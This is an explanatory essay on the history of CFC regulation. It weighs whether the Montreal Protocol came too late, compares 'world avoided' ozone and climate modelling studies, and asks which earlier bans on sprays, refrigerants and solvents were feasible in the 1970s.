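Hazards differ greatly in how long the harm continues after exposure stops. In September 1854 the London doctor John Snow advised the authorities to disable a water pump that he blamed for a cholera outbreak, and they removed its handle the next day. Cholera develops within hours, so the harm from the pump ended almost as soon as people stopped drinking from it. Asbestos, by contrast, causes harm for decades. The Agency cites a forecast of 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years,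 all from exposure that had already happened. Harremoës and colleagues call such cases "pipelines" of unstoppable consequences and include CFCs among them.

The harm done by waiting also depends on how long each ozone-depleting gas stays in the air. About 7% of the methyl chloroform released in 1974 was still there when governments signed the treaty thirteen years later, compared with 78% of the CFC-11 and 88% of the CFC-12. A government could have delayed regulating methyl chloroform for a decade and undone most of the damage in the next one. Most of the CFCs released during the delay were still in the air when it ended, so on this measure the delay looks bad, even though it was short by historical standards.

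The method has two weaknesses. The total depends on which earlier ban is assumed, since a ban on sprays alone would have kept far less CFC out of the air than a ban on all uses. The method also doesn't measure blame. A tonne released in 1965 does as much harm as one released in 1980, but nobody knew about the harm in 1965.

The European Environment Agency's editors would partly dispute that last point. In their conclusions, they class CFCs before 1974 as a case of ignorance, where people don't know the possible outcomes, rather than uncertainty, where they know the outcomes but not the odds, or risk, where they know both. But in *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter of the same volume, they suggest that CFCs carried warning signs from the start: the chemicals were artificial and new, lasted a very long time, and would spread everywhere.

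This isn't a convincing argument for an early ban, which would have made refrigerator makers in the 1930s keep using poisonous coolants because of a danger that no one could identify. It is a much better argument for checking where the gas was going. Lovelock did that out of curiosity around 1971, some four decades after chemists first made CFCs.

### What the evidence justified at the time

The Agency asked for judgements based on "the spirit of the times" and not on hindsight. This standard is the fairest but the hardest to apply, because anyone using it must judge what scientists knew at each date, what action would have cost, and how much proof is enough.

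The usual guide is the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should sometimes act against a serious danger before they have strong proof of it. It first became an explicit policy in Germany's Clean Air Act of 1974, the year of Molina and Rowland's paper. The German version also included early research and costs in proportion to the likely benefits. The phrase "precautionary measures" appears in the preamble to the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The most quoted definition, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

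CFCs met that definition in the mid-1970s, because the damage would be practically irreversible within a lifetime and cheap measures were available, at least for spray cans. But the definition only rules out requiring full certainty, and leaves open how much certainty is enough. The Agency's editors point out that the standard could range from "reasonable grounds for concern", the European Commission's phrase, to "beyond reasonable doubt", the standard used in criminal courts.

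Much of the argument about CFCs depends on how much evidence one requires before regulating. The American task force of June 1975 found "legitimate cause for concern", which is nearly the Commission's test word for word. By that test, the 1987 treaty came twelve years late. Someone who required observed ozone loss with a probable cause would have had to wait until the end of 1986, when 18 scientists returned from an Antarctic expedition and reported that chemistry involving man-made chlorine and bromine gases "probably" played an important part in the ozone hole. The treaty followed in less than a year. By Morris's account, someone who insisted on certainty would have had to wait until late 1988, a year after the treaty.

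Snow could show who was dying of cholera but not how the water killed them, and the germ remained unidentified for another thirty years. Molina and Rowland, by contrast, could explain how CFCs would destroy ozone before anyone had seen it happen. Politicians seem to find it much harder to act on this kind of evidence.

**When waiting makes sense.** Waiting can be sensible if it buys better information. Suppose research will settle the question in *T* years, and governments will then do the right thing. Let *p* be the chance that the theory is right, *D* the harm that each further year of emissions commits the world to if it is right, *C* the yearly cost of going without the product, and *K* the one-off cost of converting factories. A ban today costs *C* in each of the *T* years. It also wastes *K* if the theory proves wrong. (If the theory is right, somebody has to pay *K* sooner or later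 anyway.) Waiting costs *p* × *D* a year on average. Acting now is therefore better when

*p* × *D* × *T* > *C* × *T* + (1 − *p*) × *K*

With invented values of 10 for *D*, 1 for *C* and 20 for *K*, and research that will settle the question in a year, waiting is better unless the theory is more than 70% likely to be right. If the research will take thirteen years, the threshold drops to 22%. If conversion costs almost nothing, the threshold is 10% however long the research takes.

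This fits the history of the 1970s rather well. Deodorant makers could switch to other propellants or to pumps without much trouble, so even a modest chance of disaster justified a ban. Alexander Schmidt, head of the US Food and Drug Administration, summed up the case for a ban as "negligible benefit measured against possible catastrophic risk". Converting refrigerators, however, would have been expensive, and nobody had a good replacement ready. The task force was also reasonable to wait a year for the National Academy of Sciences. It is much harder to find values that justify a thirteen-year wait, unless one thought the theory very unlikely.

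The calculation assumes that research will settle the question, and this assumption was weak for CFCs. The task force had already warned that waiting for a measured fall in ozone would leave another decade of loss to come. In 1981 Alan Miller, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, told a US Senate committee that decisions under uncertainty were inevitable and that waiting ten more years would cost a lot. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, told governments in 1982 that if observations proved the theory, the extra ultraviolet light would already be a legacy for future generations.

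The discovery of the ozone hole finally settled the matter. *Twelve late lessons* calls the discovery essentially an accident, a by-product of measurements made for other purposes. A satellite programme designed to monitor ozone had detected the loss earlier, but its analysts set the readings aside as suspect.

### A model of precaution, or a late lesson

Morris wrote for the Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development, a campaigning research group, under the supervision of Stephen Andersen, lead author of the Andersen et al. chronology. Morris calls the treaty the first complete application of the precautionary principle to the global environment. The case for this is strong, because governments agreed to limit profitable and useful products before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole, and for the benefit of people decades away. They also wrote regular reviews into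 the treaty so that they could tighten it as the science improved, and they did. No earlier treaty had tried anything similar on a world scale. Production and use of more than 98% of ozone-depleting substances has since ended.

The best evidence that the regulation was precautionary comes from before the treaty. The boycotts and spray bans of the 1970s took place before anyone had measured any ozone loss. By 1987 the governments in Montreal knew about the ozone hole, though they couldn't be sure what had caused it. Their decision to act without that certainty can be called precautionary, but the cut they signed was too small to stop CFC-11 from building up.

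Farman (1990), in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, wrote that the end of the problem seemed to be in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement". He added that no one was dead or harmed, but eleven years later the preface to *Late lessons* forecast some thousands of extra skin cancers over the next half-century. His phrase fits the period from 1974 to 1985, when governments outside a small group had in effect decided to wait for proof, and proof they weren't looking for turned up in time to be useful. If the ozone loss had been spread thinly over the globe, as the early models predicted, it might have taken many more years to notice.

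The Agency's editors go further and describe the period from 1974 until firm evidence of damage arrived as "regulatory neglect". That is fair for Western Europe, and for refrigeration, foam and solvents nearly everywhere, but too sweeping as a general description. Their own introduction lists the American spray ban, which came years ahead of most of Europe, as an example of precaution, and emissions stayed roughly flat for a decade after 1975.

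People who took part in the events are on both sides of this dispute. Miller and Marco González, who once ran the treaty's secretariat, advised Morris. Their view of the treaty as an achievement and Farman's view of it as a narrow escape are both what one might expect given their roles.

Mégie (2006) takes a position in between. He accepts that governments adopted strict rules while large scientific uncertainties remained. He also builds a "counter-factual scenario" based on the precautionary principle, in which governments acted sooner, and finds that this would have prevented the problem or eased it faster at a modest extra cost. Willi and colleagues combine the same two judgements when they credit the treaty and then model a ban in the 1970s. The judgements are compatible because a delay can be reasonable given the evidence at the time and still cause harm that one can try to measure.

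### Costs and benefits in hindsight

The last standard is whether earlier action would have been worth the money, regardless of what anyone knew at the time. Applying it requires estimates of the cost of replacing CFCs at the earlier date and the harm avoided, and a way to express both in the same units.

The Agency's editors doubt that the last of these is possible. Their contributors found costs and benefits the hardest of the four questions, and the editors say there is no credible way to reduce the pros and cons to a single figure, partly because they fall on different people. Hairspray firms would have paid in 1975, while the people spared cancer would have been children at the time or not yet born. Andersen and Clubb (Mikael Skou Andersen, not Stephen Andersen) argue in *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction* that there is still a practical reason to try, because policymakers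 often respond to an early warning only after someone has estimated what inaction will cost.

Others have repeated a figure from their chapter. In slides about the Agency's second volume, CHE (2013), a network concerned with health and the environment, credited action from 1987 with avoiding 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. It also credited the phase-out with avoiding greenhouse gases equal to 215 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over two decades, worth €2,150 billion. That value is the tonnage multiplied by €10, so at €50 a tonne the same avoided emissions would be worth €10,750 billion.

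Hindsight also distorts estimates of what an earlier ban would have cost. *Twelve late lessons* notes that CFC prices left out the damage CFCs did, which kept better substitutes off the market for too long. Companies developed many replacements only once they had to, so the cost of switching in the 1990s is a poor guide to the cost in 1975. Switching in 1975 could have cost more because substitutes weren't ready, or companies might just have started looking for them sooner.

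CHE's estimate of 20 million avoided cancers compares acting in 1987 with not acting at all, so even a perfect version of it would not show whether the treaty was late. A treaty signed in 1977 would have avoided nearly all of the same cancers, and the harm from the delay is only the additional cases that the earlier treaty would have prevented.

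## Choosing the comparison: no treaty, or an earlier one

CHE's figure of 20 million avoided cancers, like nearly all published figures on CFCs, compares the treaty with a world that never had one. Atmospheric scientists call this scenario the "world avoided" and have modelled it repeatedly since 1996. In the longest runs, the ozone layer collapses over the whole planet by about 2060. Very few researchers have modelled a world that banned CFCs sooner.

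Let *H* be the harm that has occurred in a given world by a chosen year. Then

prevented by the treaty = *H*(no treaty) − *H*(what happened)

cost of the delay = *H*(what happened) − *H*(earlier ban)

The only term in both lines is *H*(what happened), the harm that occurs even with the treaty as governments carried it out. An earlier ban could not have prevented more than that. The first line has no such limit, because the treaty appears to have prevented more the worse we imagine the world without it.

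### Early estimates

*The ozone layer* (Prather, Midgley and Rowland, 1996) contains the earliest of these estimates, and *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) summarises its method. In the scenario, ozone-depleting substances grew by about 5–7% a year from 1974, when Rowland helped to issue the original warning, as they might have done if nobody had understood the danger. The model tracked latitude and altitude but averaged out differences between east and west, and it kept air movement fixed regardless of ozone loss. Real ozone loss cools the stratosphere and changes its winds, so the team stopped the calculation when the simulated global loss reached 10%, in 1999.

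Morgenstern and colleagues (2008), in *The world avoided by the Montreal Protocol*, used a three-dimensional model that did include those effects, but they compared two snapshots without simulating the years in between. One snapshot had 3.5 parts per billion of chlorine in the stratosphere, roughly the amount at the time. The other had 9, which they thought the stratosphere could have reached by about 2030. With the extra chlorine, ozone fell everywhere, by more than 35% in parts of the upper stratosphere and more than 20% over both poles. Surface temperatures at high latitudes also changed by more than 1°C, because ozone loss shifts the prevailing winds. These temperature changes came from ozone loss alone, since the team left out the warming from the CFCs themselves.

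Stratospheric chlorine reaches 9 parts per billion in about 2002 in the 1996 study, about 2019 in Newman's and about 2030 in Morgenstern's. Nobody disputes the chemistry behind these dates, which span nearly three decades mainly because the modellers made different guesses about how much CFC people would have bought.

### Running the model to 2065

The best-known no-treaty figures come from a mostly NASA team led by Newman. They ran a three-dimensional atmospheric model from 1974 to 2065, with production of the main ozone-depleting substances growing by 3% a year. In the model, global ozone was 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065. The ozone hole lasted all year in both polar regions instead of only in spring. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern middle latitudes in summer.

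In the tropics, by contrast, simulated ozone in the lower stratosphere hardly changed until about 2053, and then almost all of it disappeared within five years. Garcia, Kinnison and Marsh (2012), in *"World avoided" simulations with the Whole Atmosphere Community Climate Model*, found the same collapse with an independent model and traced its causes. Greenhouse gases speed up the slow rise of air in the tropics, and rising air cools. In the 2040s the lower tropical stratosphere first becomes cold enough for the particle reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. Ozone warms the air around it by absorbing sunlight, so its loss cools the air further, which frees more chlorine.

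To test how much the collapse depended on this loop, Garcia's team switched off the particle reactions in the tropics. The collapse still happened, but five to ten years later, because by then there was too much chlorine for the ordinary reservoirs to hold. Two models built by different groups agree on the outcome, and it doesn't depend on the most delicate part of the chemistry. By 2070 the ozone overhead was down to about 100 Dobson units in the tropics and middle latitudes, and under 50 over Antarctica. The UV index, a scale of sunburn risk on which 11 counts as extreme, went above 35 in the tropics.

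Garcia's scenario begins in 1985, with the amounts of the gases in the air growing by 3.5% a year, so it describes a world without the treaty. Newman's begins in 1974 and assumes that Molina and Rowland never gave their warning, so it leaves out the boycotts and spray bans of the 1970s as well as the treaty. People tend to forget this when they use the numbers. NASA Earth Observatory, which cites the study, credits "international agreements" with dealing with the threat, and Newman's introduction describes measuring the Montreal Protocol against a world without it, but some of the loss was avoided because American shoppers stopped buying CFC hairspray in 1975.

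Both studies also include the effects of controls that were not in the treaty's 1987 text. Their scenarios let methyl chloroform and methyl bromide, a pesticide gas, grow along with the CFCs, but governments added those two to the treaty only later. The figures therefore compare the whole series of agreements, including London and Copenhagen, with no treaty.

### Warming, and damaged plants

CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. *Reduction in surface climate change achieved by the 1987 Montreal Protocol* argues that people often overlook the warming that the treaty avoided because they treat ozone loss and climate change as unrelated problems.

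Newman's model couldn't calculate this warming properly because it took ocean temperatures from a separate climate simulation that didn't include the extra CFCs. The team could only estimate very roughly that the gases would have added 0.25°C by 2010. Garcia's model included a full ocean. It showed the world warming by about 2.5°C between 2005 and 2070 without the treaty and by about 1.5°C with it, a difference of about 1°C.

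Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, also included damage to plants. Strong ultraviolet light stunts plants, so they take less carbon dioxide out of the air. The team linked models of ozone, climate, plant damage and the carbon cycle, and assumed CFC growth of 3% a year, according to UKCEH's *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change*. In the simulations without the treaty, plants and soils held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of the century, and the air held an extra 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide. That extra carbon dioxide would have added 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming.

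Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts the total additional warming at 2.5°C by 2100. CEEDS's *The beneficial climate impact of the Montreal Protocol through protecting plants* attributes 1.7°C of this to the gases' own greenhouse effect, so the damaged plants account for about 0.8°C.

The plant results are much less certain than the rest. *Avoided damage to the terrestrial carbon sink due to the Montreal Protocol* (2021) uses a rule that plants grow 3% less for every 10% increase in ultraviolet. Biologists can test such a rule at moderate doses, but Young's team had to assume that it still holds at levels no plant has been exposed to outdoors. Young told Eos that by the end of the simulations, plants in the world without the treaty were taking up only 15% as much carbon as in the world with it.

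| Study | Growth without regulation | Model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prather and colleagues | About 5–7% a year from 1974 | Two-dimensional, fixed winds | 10% of global ozone lost by 1999 |
| Morgenstern and colleagues | None; chlorine fixed at 9 parts per billion | Three-dimensional snapshot | Over 20% of ozone lost at the poles; regional temperature changes above 1°C |
| Newman and colleagues | 3% a year from 1974 | Three-dimensional, ocean temperatures set in advance | 17% of global ozone lost by 2020, 67% by 2065 |
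| Garcia and colleagues | 3.5% a year from 1985 | Three-dimensional, with a full ocean | Worldwide ozone collapse from the 2040s; about 1°C of extra warming by 2070 |
| Young and colleagues | 3% a year | Linked models of ozone, climate and plants | About 2.5°C of extra warming by 2100 |

### No treaty, and no warning either

*The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* (Velders, Andersen and colleagues, 2007) is a climate study, and it comes closest to separating the treaty from what happened before it. It compares three scenarios. The first follows real events up to 2004, then assumes every country complies with the treaty. In the second, governments never sign the Montreal Protocol, and ozone-depleting substances grow by 2–3% a year from 1987. In the third, Molina and Rowland never publish, CFC-11 and CFC-12 grow by 3–7% a year from 1975, and the other gases grow by 3%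 a year from 1987.

Velders's team calculated each world's emissions and radiative forcing. They converted a year's emissions into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a century, so a tonne of CFC-12 counts as about 11,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Radiative forcing is the change that the gases already in the air make to the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. The emissions below are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

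| World | Emissions, 1988 | Emissions, 2010 | Forcing, 1988 | Forcing, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 9.4 | 1.4 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| No treaty | 9.6 | 15–18 | 0.26 | 0.60–0.65 |
| No warning | 12–18 | 24–76 | 0.30–0.34 | 0.8–1.6 |
| Carbon dioxide, for comparison | 22 | 29–35 | 1.25 | 1.8 |

By 2010 the treaty had avoided 0.28–0.33 watts per square metre of forcing. The net saving was smaller, because ozone is a greenhouse gas and some of the CFC substitutes, called HFCs, also trap heat. Losing ozone cools the planet a little, which cancels about a fifth of the CFCs' warming. After both effects, the saving was 0.20–0.25 watts per square metre, or 9.7 to 12.5 billion tonnes a year of carbon dioxide equivalent. The Kyoto Protocol, the first climate treaty with binding limits, aimed at a cut of about 2 billion tonnes in its first period. The ozone treaty's net saving was five or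 six times that, although protecting the climate was not its purpose.

The gap between the no-warning world and the no-treaty world is an estimate of what the boycotts, spray bans and voluntary cuts in a handful of countries achieved. In 1988, emissions were between a fifth and a half lower than they would have been without the warning. The estimate for 2010 depends on the growth rate. If everything grows at 3%, forcing reaches about 0.8 without the warning and 0.65 without the treaty. The difference of 0.15 is nearly half of what the treaty had prevented by then.

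At 7% growth the difference is about 0.95, three times the treaty's saving. But this figure assumes that CFC-11 and CFC-12 would have kept growing at 7% until 2010 in the no-warning world, but at no more than 3% after 1987 in the no-treaty world. Much of the 0.95 comes from that mismatch rather than from the early action.

Even the 0.15 probably overstates the effect of early action. In 1988 the two scenarios differed by only 0.04 to 0.08 watts per square metre. The rest of the gap opened later, as emissions in the no-warning scenario kept growing from a higher starting point without a treaty. If governments had still signed the treaty in 1987 without a decade of spray bans beforehand, the effect of early action would have been closer to the 1988 figure, plus the effect of any extra CFCs that later leaked from equipment. Velders's team did not model that scenario. It would be a strange one,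 because the 1987 negotiators were working from Molina and Rowland's theory.

The "delay" that Velders and colleagues report in this study is a climate benefit, not the time governments took to act. They attribute a delay of 7–12 years to the treaty, and of 13–18 or 31–45 years, depending on the growth rate, to the warning and everything after it. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) still quotes these figures. Forcing from carbon dioxide was rising by about 0.03 or 0.04 watts per square metre a year, so avoiding 0.3 watts per square metre offset roughly a decade of that rise.

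### How much rests on 3% a year

The assumption that production grows 3% a year is easier to defend than it looks. Over ninety years it multiplies production by about fourteen, so it may seem to account for all the frightening results.

Velders's team argue that mature markets such as refrigeration and foam tend to grow about as fast as the economy. They also cite a forecast of 2.8% a year between 2002 and 2015 for CFCs and their replacements together, which suggests that people wanted more cooling and insulation whatever gas was in it. Actual production supports them too. It slipped from about 910,000 tonnes in 1974 to 850,000 in 1979, after the spray bans, and then climbed to 1,170,000 by 1987. That is about 4% a year over the last eight years before the treaty. (Emissions stayed flatter than this because the bank was growing.)

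The scenario's figure for 2065 also seems reasonable on a rough check. Fifteen times the 1974 output, shared among about ten billion people, is 1.3 kilograms each. That is about two-thirds of what Americans used in 1974, when they averaged some 2.1 kilograms each and accounted for about half of the world's CFC use.

The weak assumption in Newman's scenario is that nobody would have reacted. Global ozone is down by 17% in 2020, well above the 5 to 10% that the American task force thought detectable, so scientists would have noticed the loss long before then. In reality, rich countries ended production less than eleven years after the ozone hole paper. If countries in the scenario had waited until the loss reached 17% and then reacted at the same speed, they would have stopped making CFCs by about 2031, some twenty years before the ozone collapse in the tropics.

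The modellers mostly accept this. Garcia's team write that a worldwide collapse would probably bring "a quick societal response". Young told Advanced Science News, in *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming*, that "we can hope that we never would have reached" the world in the simulation. Velders's team say that without the treaty, governments would almost certainly have put most of these gases into the Kyoto Protocol, though later and with larger industries to dismantle. IGSD quotes a statement that the treaty avoids about 0.5–1°C of warming by mid-century, compared with "an extreme scenario" of 3–3.5% growth. Newman's team say they ran the model as far as 2065 because nobody can predict how high CFC levels would have gone, and a long run covers a range of levels. On that reading, the study shows what a given amount of chlorine would do and does not forecast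 conditions in 2065.

The scenarios also ignore how growth in CFC output would affect the reaction to it. At 7% growth a year, ozone damage would occur sooner, and so would proof of it. Prather's team projected a 10% loss of global ozone by 1999, and it is hard to imagine countries still raising CFC output in 2010 after that.

A long delay before any ban is more believable in the no-warning world than in the no-treaty world. A no-treaty world that starts in 1987 already has the ozone hole, the theory that explains it and an aircraft taking measurements inside it, so another seventy years of inaction is very hard to believe. In a no-warning world, the hole would have opened sooner because there would have been more chlorine, but scientists would have had to work out its cause from scratch.

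### What a late reaction could have undone

In an extra run by Garcia's team, the world follows the no-treaty path until 2057 and then stops all emissions at once. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the equator returns to normal in about five years, because the gases that do the most damage there are short-lived. They are mainly methyl chloroform and methyl bromide, and methyl bromide lasts less than a year in the air.

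The long-lived CFCs do their damage elsewhere, and stopping emissions helps much less. Simulated ozone over the South Pole was about 50 Dobson units in 2057 and only 60 to 100 in the following years. CFC-12 in the air fell by just 12% by 2070. Surface warming in the 2060s was nearly as large as if emissions had never stopped, partly because the oceans respond slowly.

So the criticism of the growth assumption weakens some no-treaty results much more than others. The 67% loss of global ozone assumes that people would have kept producing CFCs through more than a decade of obvious catastrophe, so it isn't a realistic estimate of what the treaty prevented. The polar losses and the warming don't depend on that assumption, because they build up early from gases that stay in the atmosphere for a century. A government that reacted only when the damage became obvious would have been unable to avoid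 a good part of them.

### The missing world

Better growth assumptions would improve the estimate of what the treaty prevented, but would not show how much harm the delay caused. Calculating that harm requires simulating a world in which CFCs ended sooner, and none of these studies does so. Mongabay's *In saving the ozone layer we avoided even more intense global warming* (2021) quotes Young's team as saying that ozone could be useful for studying "the effects of delay or dilution of a global policy response". The team's own simulations include only a treaty on time or no treaty.

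Velders's figures at least give an upper limit on the forcing that the delay added. An earlier ban could not have prevented more than the total forcing from ozone-depleting substances, which was 0.32 watts per square metre in 2010. Part of that was already unavoidable by the time of the warning. The gases in the air in 1975 had a forcing of 0.12, and given the lifetimes of CFC-11 and CFC-12, 50% to 70% of them would still have been there in 2010. Even if all emissions had stopped at the end of 1975, the forcing in 2010 would have been about 0.25 lower.

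That upper limit on the delay's effect is surprisingly close to the 0.28 to 0.33 that the treaty itself had prevented over its first two decades, to 2010, before the offsets. The two diverge only later. In Garcia's no-treaty world, the forcing from these gases reaches 4 watts per square metre by 2070, while in the real world it is slowly falling, and so is the most that the delay could have added. The delay therefore looks trivial beside the treaty's achievement if they are compared in 2070, but not if they are compared in 2010.

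The 0.25 is an upper limit because nobody could have stopped every leak in 1975. A realistic estimate has to assume a ban that governments could have carried out. Willi and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on the 2007 climate study, later tried to model one.

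## Which faster ban was possible

An earlier ban is a fair comparison only if governments could have carried it out with the science, products and politics of the time. They could not have banned all CFCs in 1974. Science and cost would have allowed a worldwide ban on CFC sprays by about 1980, and four countries banned them on their own. A ban would have been harder for refrigeration, foams and solvents, which together used nearly half of all CFCs. Chemists had a good idea of what might replace CFCs in these uses, but nobody had learned to make the replacements cheaply, and companies stopped trying around 1981.

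### Forecasts that rose and then fell

According to AIP, Molina and Rowland predicted that the ozone layer would eventually lose 7 to 13% of its ozone if CFC production stayed at its 1974 rate. The loss would take about a century. Over the next ten years, the US National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of its own, based on much the same assumption.

| Estimate | Eventual loss of total ozone |
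|---|---|
| Molina and Rowland, 1974 | 7–13% |
| Academy, 1976 | 7.5% |
| Academy, 1979 | 16.5% |
| Academy, 1982 | 5–9% |
| Academy, 1984 | 2–4% |

Jacobs (1980) reported in *New assessments of ozone depletion* that the predicted ozone loss had jumped to 16.5%, half of which the Academy expected within 30 years. According to a British government report from about the same time, the science was too limited for such figures to mean much.

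Most of the changes in the forecast came from new laboratory measurements. A model of the ozone layer has to include about a hundred reactions, and in the mid-1970s chemists had measured some of the important ones badly. Several of these involved hydroxyl (OH), a reactive fragment of the water molecule. Hydroxyl reacts with hydrogen chloride, one of the reservoir gases, and frees its chlorine, so a model with more hydroxyl predicts more ozone loss. In 1977 chemists found that one of the reactions that make hydroxyl runs far faster than they had assumed, and the forecast ozone loss roughly doubled. Over the next few years they found that nitric acid and a related compound remove hydroxyl faster than assumed, and the forecast came down again.

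Modellers also began to include other gases. Methane turns free chlorine back into hydrogen chloride, and carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. Both gases were increasing. *The Hole Story* (1992), an article in the American libertarian magazine Reason, emphasises the Academy's 1984 conclusion that total ozone might increase. That result depends on the other gases. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later described the same pattern, in which total ozone would fall slightly and then rise if CFC use stayed level while methane and the other gases kept increasing.

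Total ozone was also hard to forecast, because the change in it is the difference between a large loss and a large gain. When chlorine thins the ozone at 40 kilometres, more ultraviolet light reaches the air below and makes new ozone there. A small change in either process can halve or double the net change. In 1982 the Academy, now part of the National Academies, criticized researchers for focusing too narrowly on the total and neglecting changes in where the ozone was.

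Reason says the predictions fluctuated "wildly", while EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), which set out the costs and benefits of the rules that put the treaty into American law, calls the results of one leading model "relatively consistent". Between 1975 and 1985, that model's forecasts of ozone loss under constant emissions averaged 12.4%, and all were within 8 points of that average. That allows a range of about 4% to 20%, which is wide for anyone who needs to know how much damage to expect, but the model never forecast that CFCs alone would increase ozone.

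A hairspray ban made sense whether the predicted ozone loss was 16% or 3%, because it cost almost nothing. For refrigerators, the size of the loss mattered much more. In the earlier invented example with a thirteen-year wait, acting at once was better if the theory had more than a 22% chance of being right. If the harm is five times smaller, roughly the fall between the 1979 and 1984 estimates, that threshold rises to 72%. There was therefore a respectable argument against banning CFC refrigerants in 1984.

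The argument turned out to be wrong because the models left out reactions on cloud particles. Willi and colleagues put the largest global ozone loss on record, in the 1990s and early 2000s, at about 5%. That is more than the Academy predicted in 1984 for a century of steady CFC emissions, though the comparison is a bit unfair because other chlorine gases, such as methyl chloroform, had also contributed by then. Nobody in 1984 could have known whether the estimate was too high or too low, but they could see that it had doubled and then fallen by more than three-quarters within eight years, so they had little reason to trust the latest figure.

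### What could replace CFCs in 1975

CFCs were easy to replace in sprays. Manufacturers could use hydrocarbons such as butane and propane, which are flammable but cost less than CFCs, or sell a pump, a stick or a roll-on. EPA estimates that in 1974 American companies made 376 million kilograms of CFC-11 and CFC-12 and put 56% of it into sprays. By the mid-1980s the share was about 5%. Rival firms sped up the change by advertising that their products contained no CFCs.

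*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua 2023), an economic study of the treaty's effect on invention, treats the spray bans as essentially "zero-cost" moves that needed no serious research. That seems about right for replacing the gas, although some firms lost business when people bought fewer aerosols of any kind. The rest of the world could have made the same switch. Sprays used 59% (close to 480,000 tonnes) of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that companies outside the communist countries produced in 1974.

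CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, but chemists knew which molecules to try. A refrigerant has to boil at a convenient temperature, so the best candidates resembled CFCs but had less chlorine. Replacing one of CFC-12's two chlorine atoms with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which does not harm ozone. Dugoua found patents on such compounds from the 1930s. Companies still had to find out whether people could safely breathe them for years, how to make them in bulk at a reasonable price, and how to redesign the compressors, seals and lubricants that suited CFCs.

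HCFC-22 was the exception, because factories already made it on a large scale. Sources disagree about how much CFC use it could have replaced. Dugoua writes that its toxicity severely limited its use outside foams. Willi and colleagues assume that it could have replaced a fifth of CFC refrigerants from 1980, which looks modest given that air conditioners already ran on it. Companies developed and tested another candidate, HFC-134a, in the 1970s, but nobody sold it until after the treaty.

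| Use | Available in the mid-1970s | Arrived later |
|---|---|---|
| Sprays | Hydrocarbons, pumps, sticks | Replacements for a few medical products |
| Soft foam, as in cushions | Methods without CFCs for most products | The remaining methods, soon afterwards |
| Insulating foam | Little | A German process that halved the CFC needed, 1989 |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | HCFC-22 for some equipment; more careful servicing | Machines to recover and recycle the gas, 1989; HFC-134a |
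| Cleaning electronics | Few firms yet depended on CFC-113 | A cleaner made from plant oils, 1988 |

The last row gives a reason to act early. In 1975 hardly anyone used CFC-113, so a government could have stopped the electronics industry from adopting it. By the 1980s the industry had built its cleaning lines around the solvent, and its concentration in the air was rising by 10% a year. Bell Laboratories and AT&T needed about a year of research to find a substitute that could replace it in half of its uses.

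Recycling needed little new science either. A mechanic who repaired a car's air conditioner in 1975 let the old gas out into the air. The machines that carmakers and EPA announced in January 1989 pumped it into a cylinder and cleaned it for reuse, which cut emissions from servicing by about half. Engineers could have built such machines in 1975, but they had no reason to, because the gas was cheap and venting it was legal.

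Most of Willi and colleagues' evidence comes from 1988 to 1990, which weakens their case. American food packagers, for example, gave up CFC-12 within a year of agreeing to, but that was in 1988, after a treaty had been signed. This is good evidence of how fast companies could move under pressure, but weaker evidence that a substitute was ready in 1975. The case works for recycling and cushions, but much less well for insulation. As late as March 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that refrigerator makers worried they might not get a substitute in commercial quantities. American factories had built 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers the year before, all with CFCs, and the makers had been counting on better CFC insulation to meet a new energy law.

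With the technology of about 1975, a determined worldwide effort could have cut CFC sales by roughly two-thirds. Sprays were about 58% of sales, and Willi and colleagues think 97% of that could have been eliminated. The estimate assumes that better servicing and less waste would have cut all other uses by a quarter. A two-thirds cut would not have stopped CFCs from building up, since EPA later calculated that this would take a cut of about 85%. Further cuts depended on substitutes that companies were only beginning to develop.

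### The research that stopped in 1981

DuPont was the largest CFC producer, with about half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1972, two years before the warning, it invited other manufacturers to a meeting about what happened to CFCs after their release, and nineteen companies went on to pay for research. In the mid-1970s, DuPont also began looking for alternatives. It said in a 1980s statement that it had published the results in 1980 and had found several compounds that were environmentally acceptable and had suitable physical properties.

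According to Dugoua, who draws on a detailed history of the industry, manufacturers stopped work on CFC substitutes around 1981 because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. *Du Pont*, a case study by campaigners, gives nearly the same facts but blames the company, saying it suspended its research once Ronald Reagan became president because it knew that nobody would force it to act.

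Replacing CFCs with a gas that cost two to five times as much would have made little difference to the people buying the products. A household refrigerator held about a kilogram of CFCs in its pipes and insulation, and the gas sold for a dollar or two a kilogram. Even at five times the price, the new gas would have added less than ten dollars to the cost of the refrigerator. But redesigning the factory would cost more than the gas, and no refrigerator maker would volunteer to pay more while its competitors did not. A rule that applied to all of them would have removed that disadvantage.

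Dugoua tested whether rules have this effect by counting the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned each of 14 chemicals in each year. Experts in the late 1980s considered these chemicals the best candidates to replace CFCs. Very few patents or articles mentioned them before 1987, and the numbers then climbed steeply.

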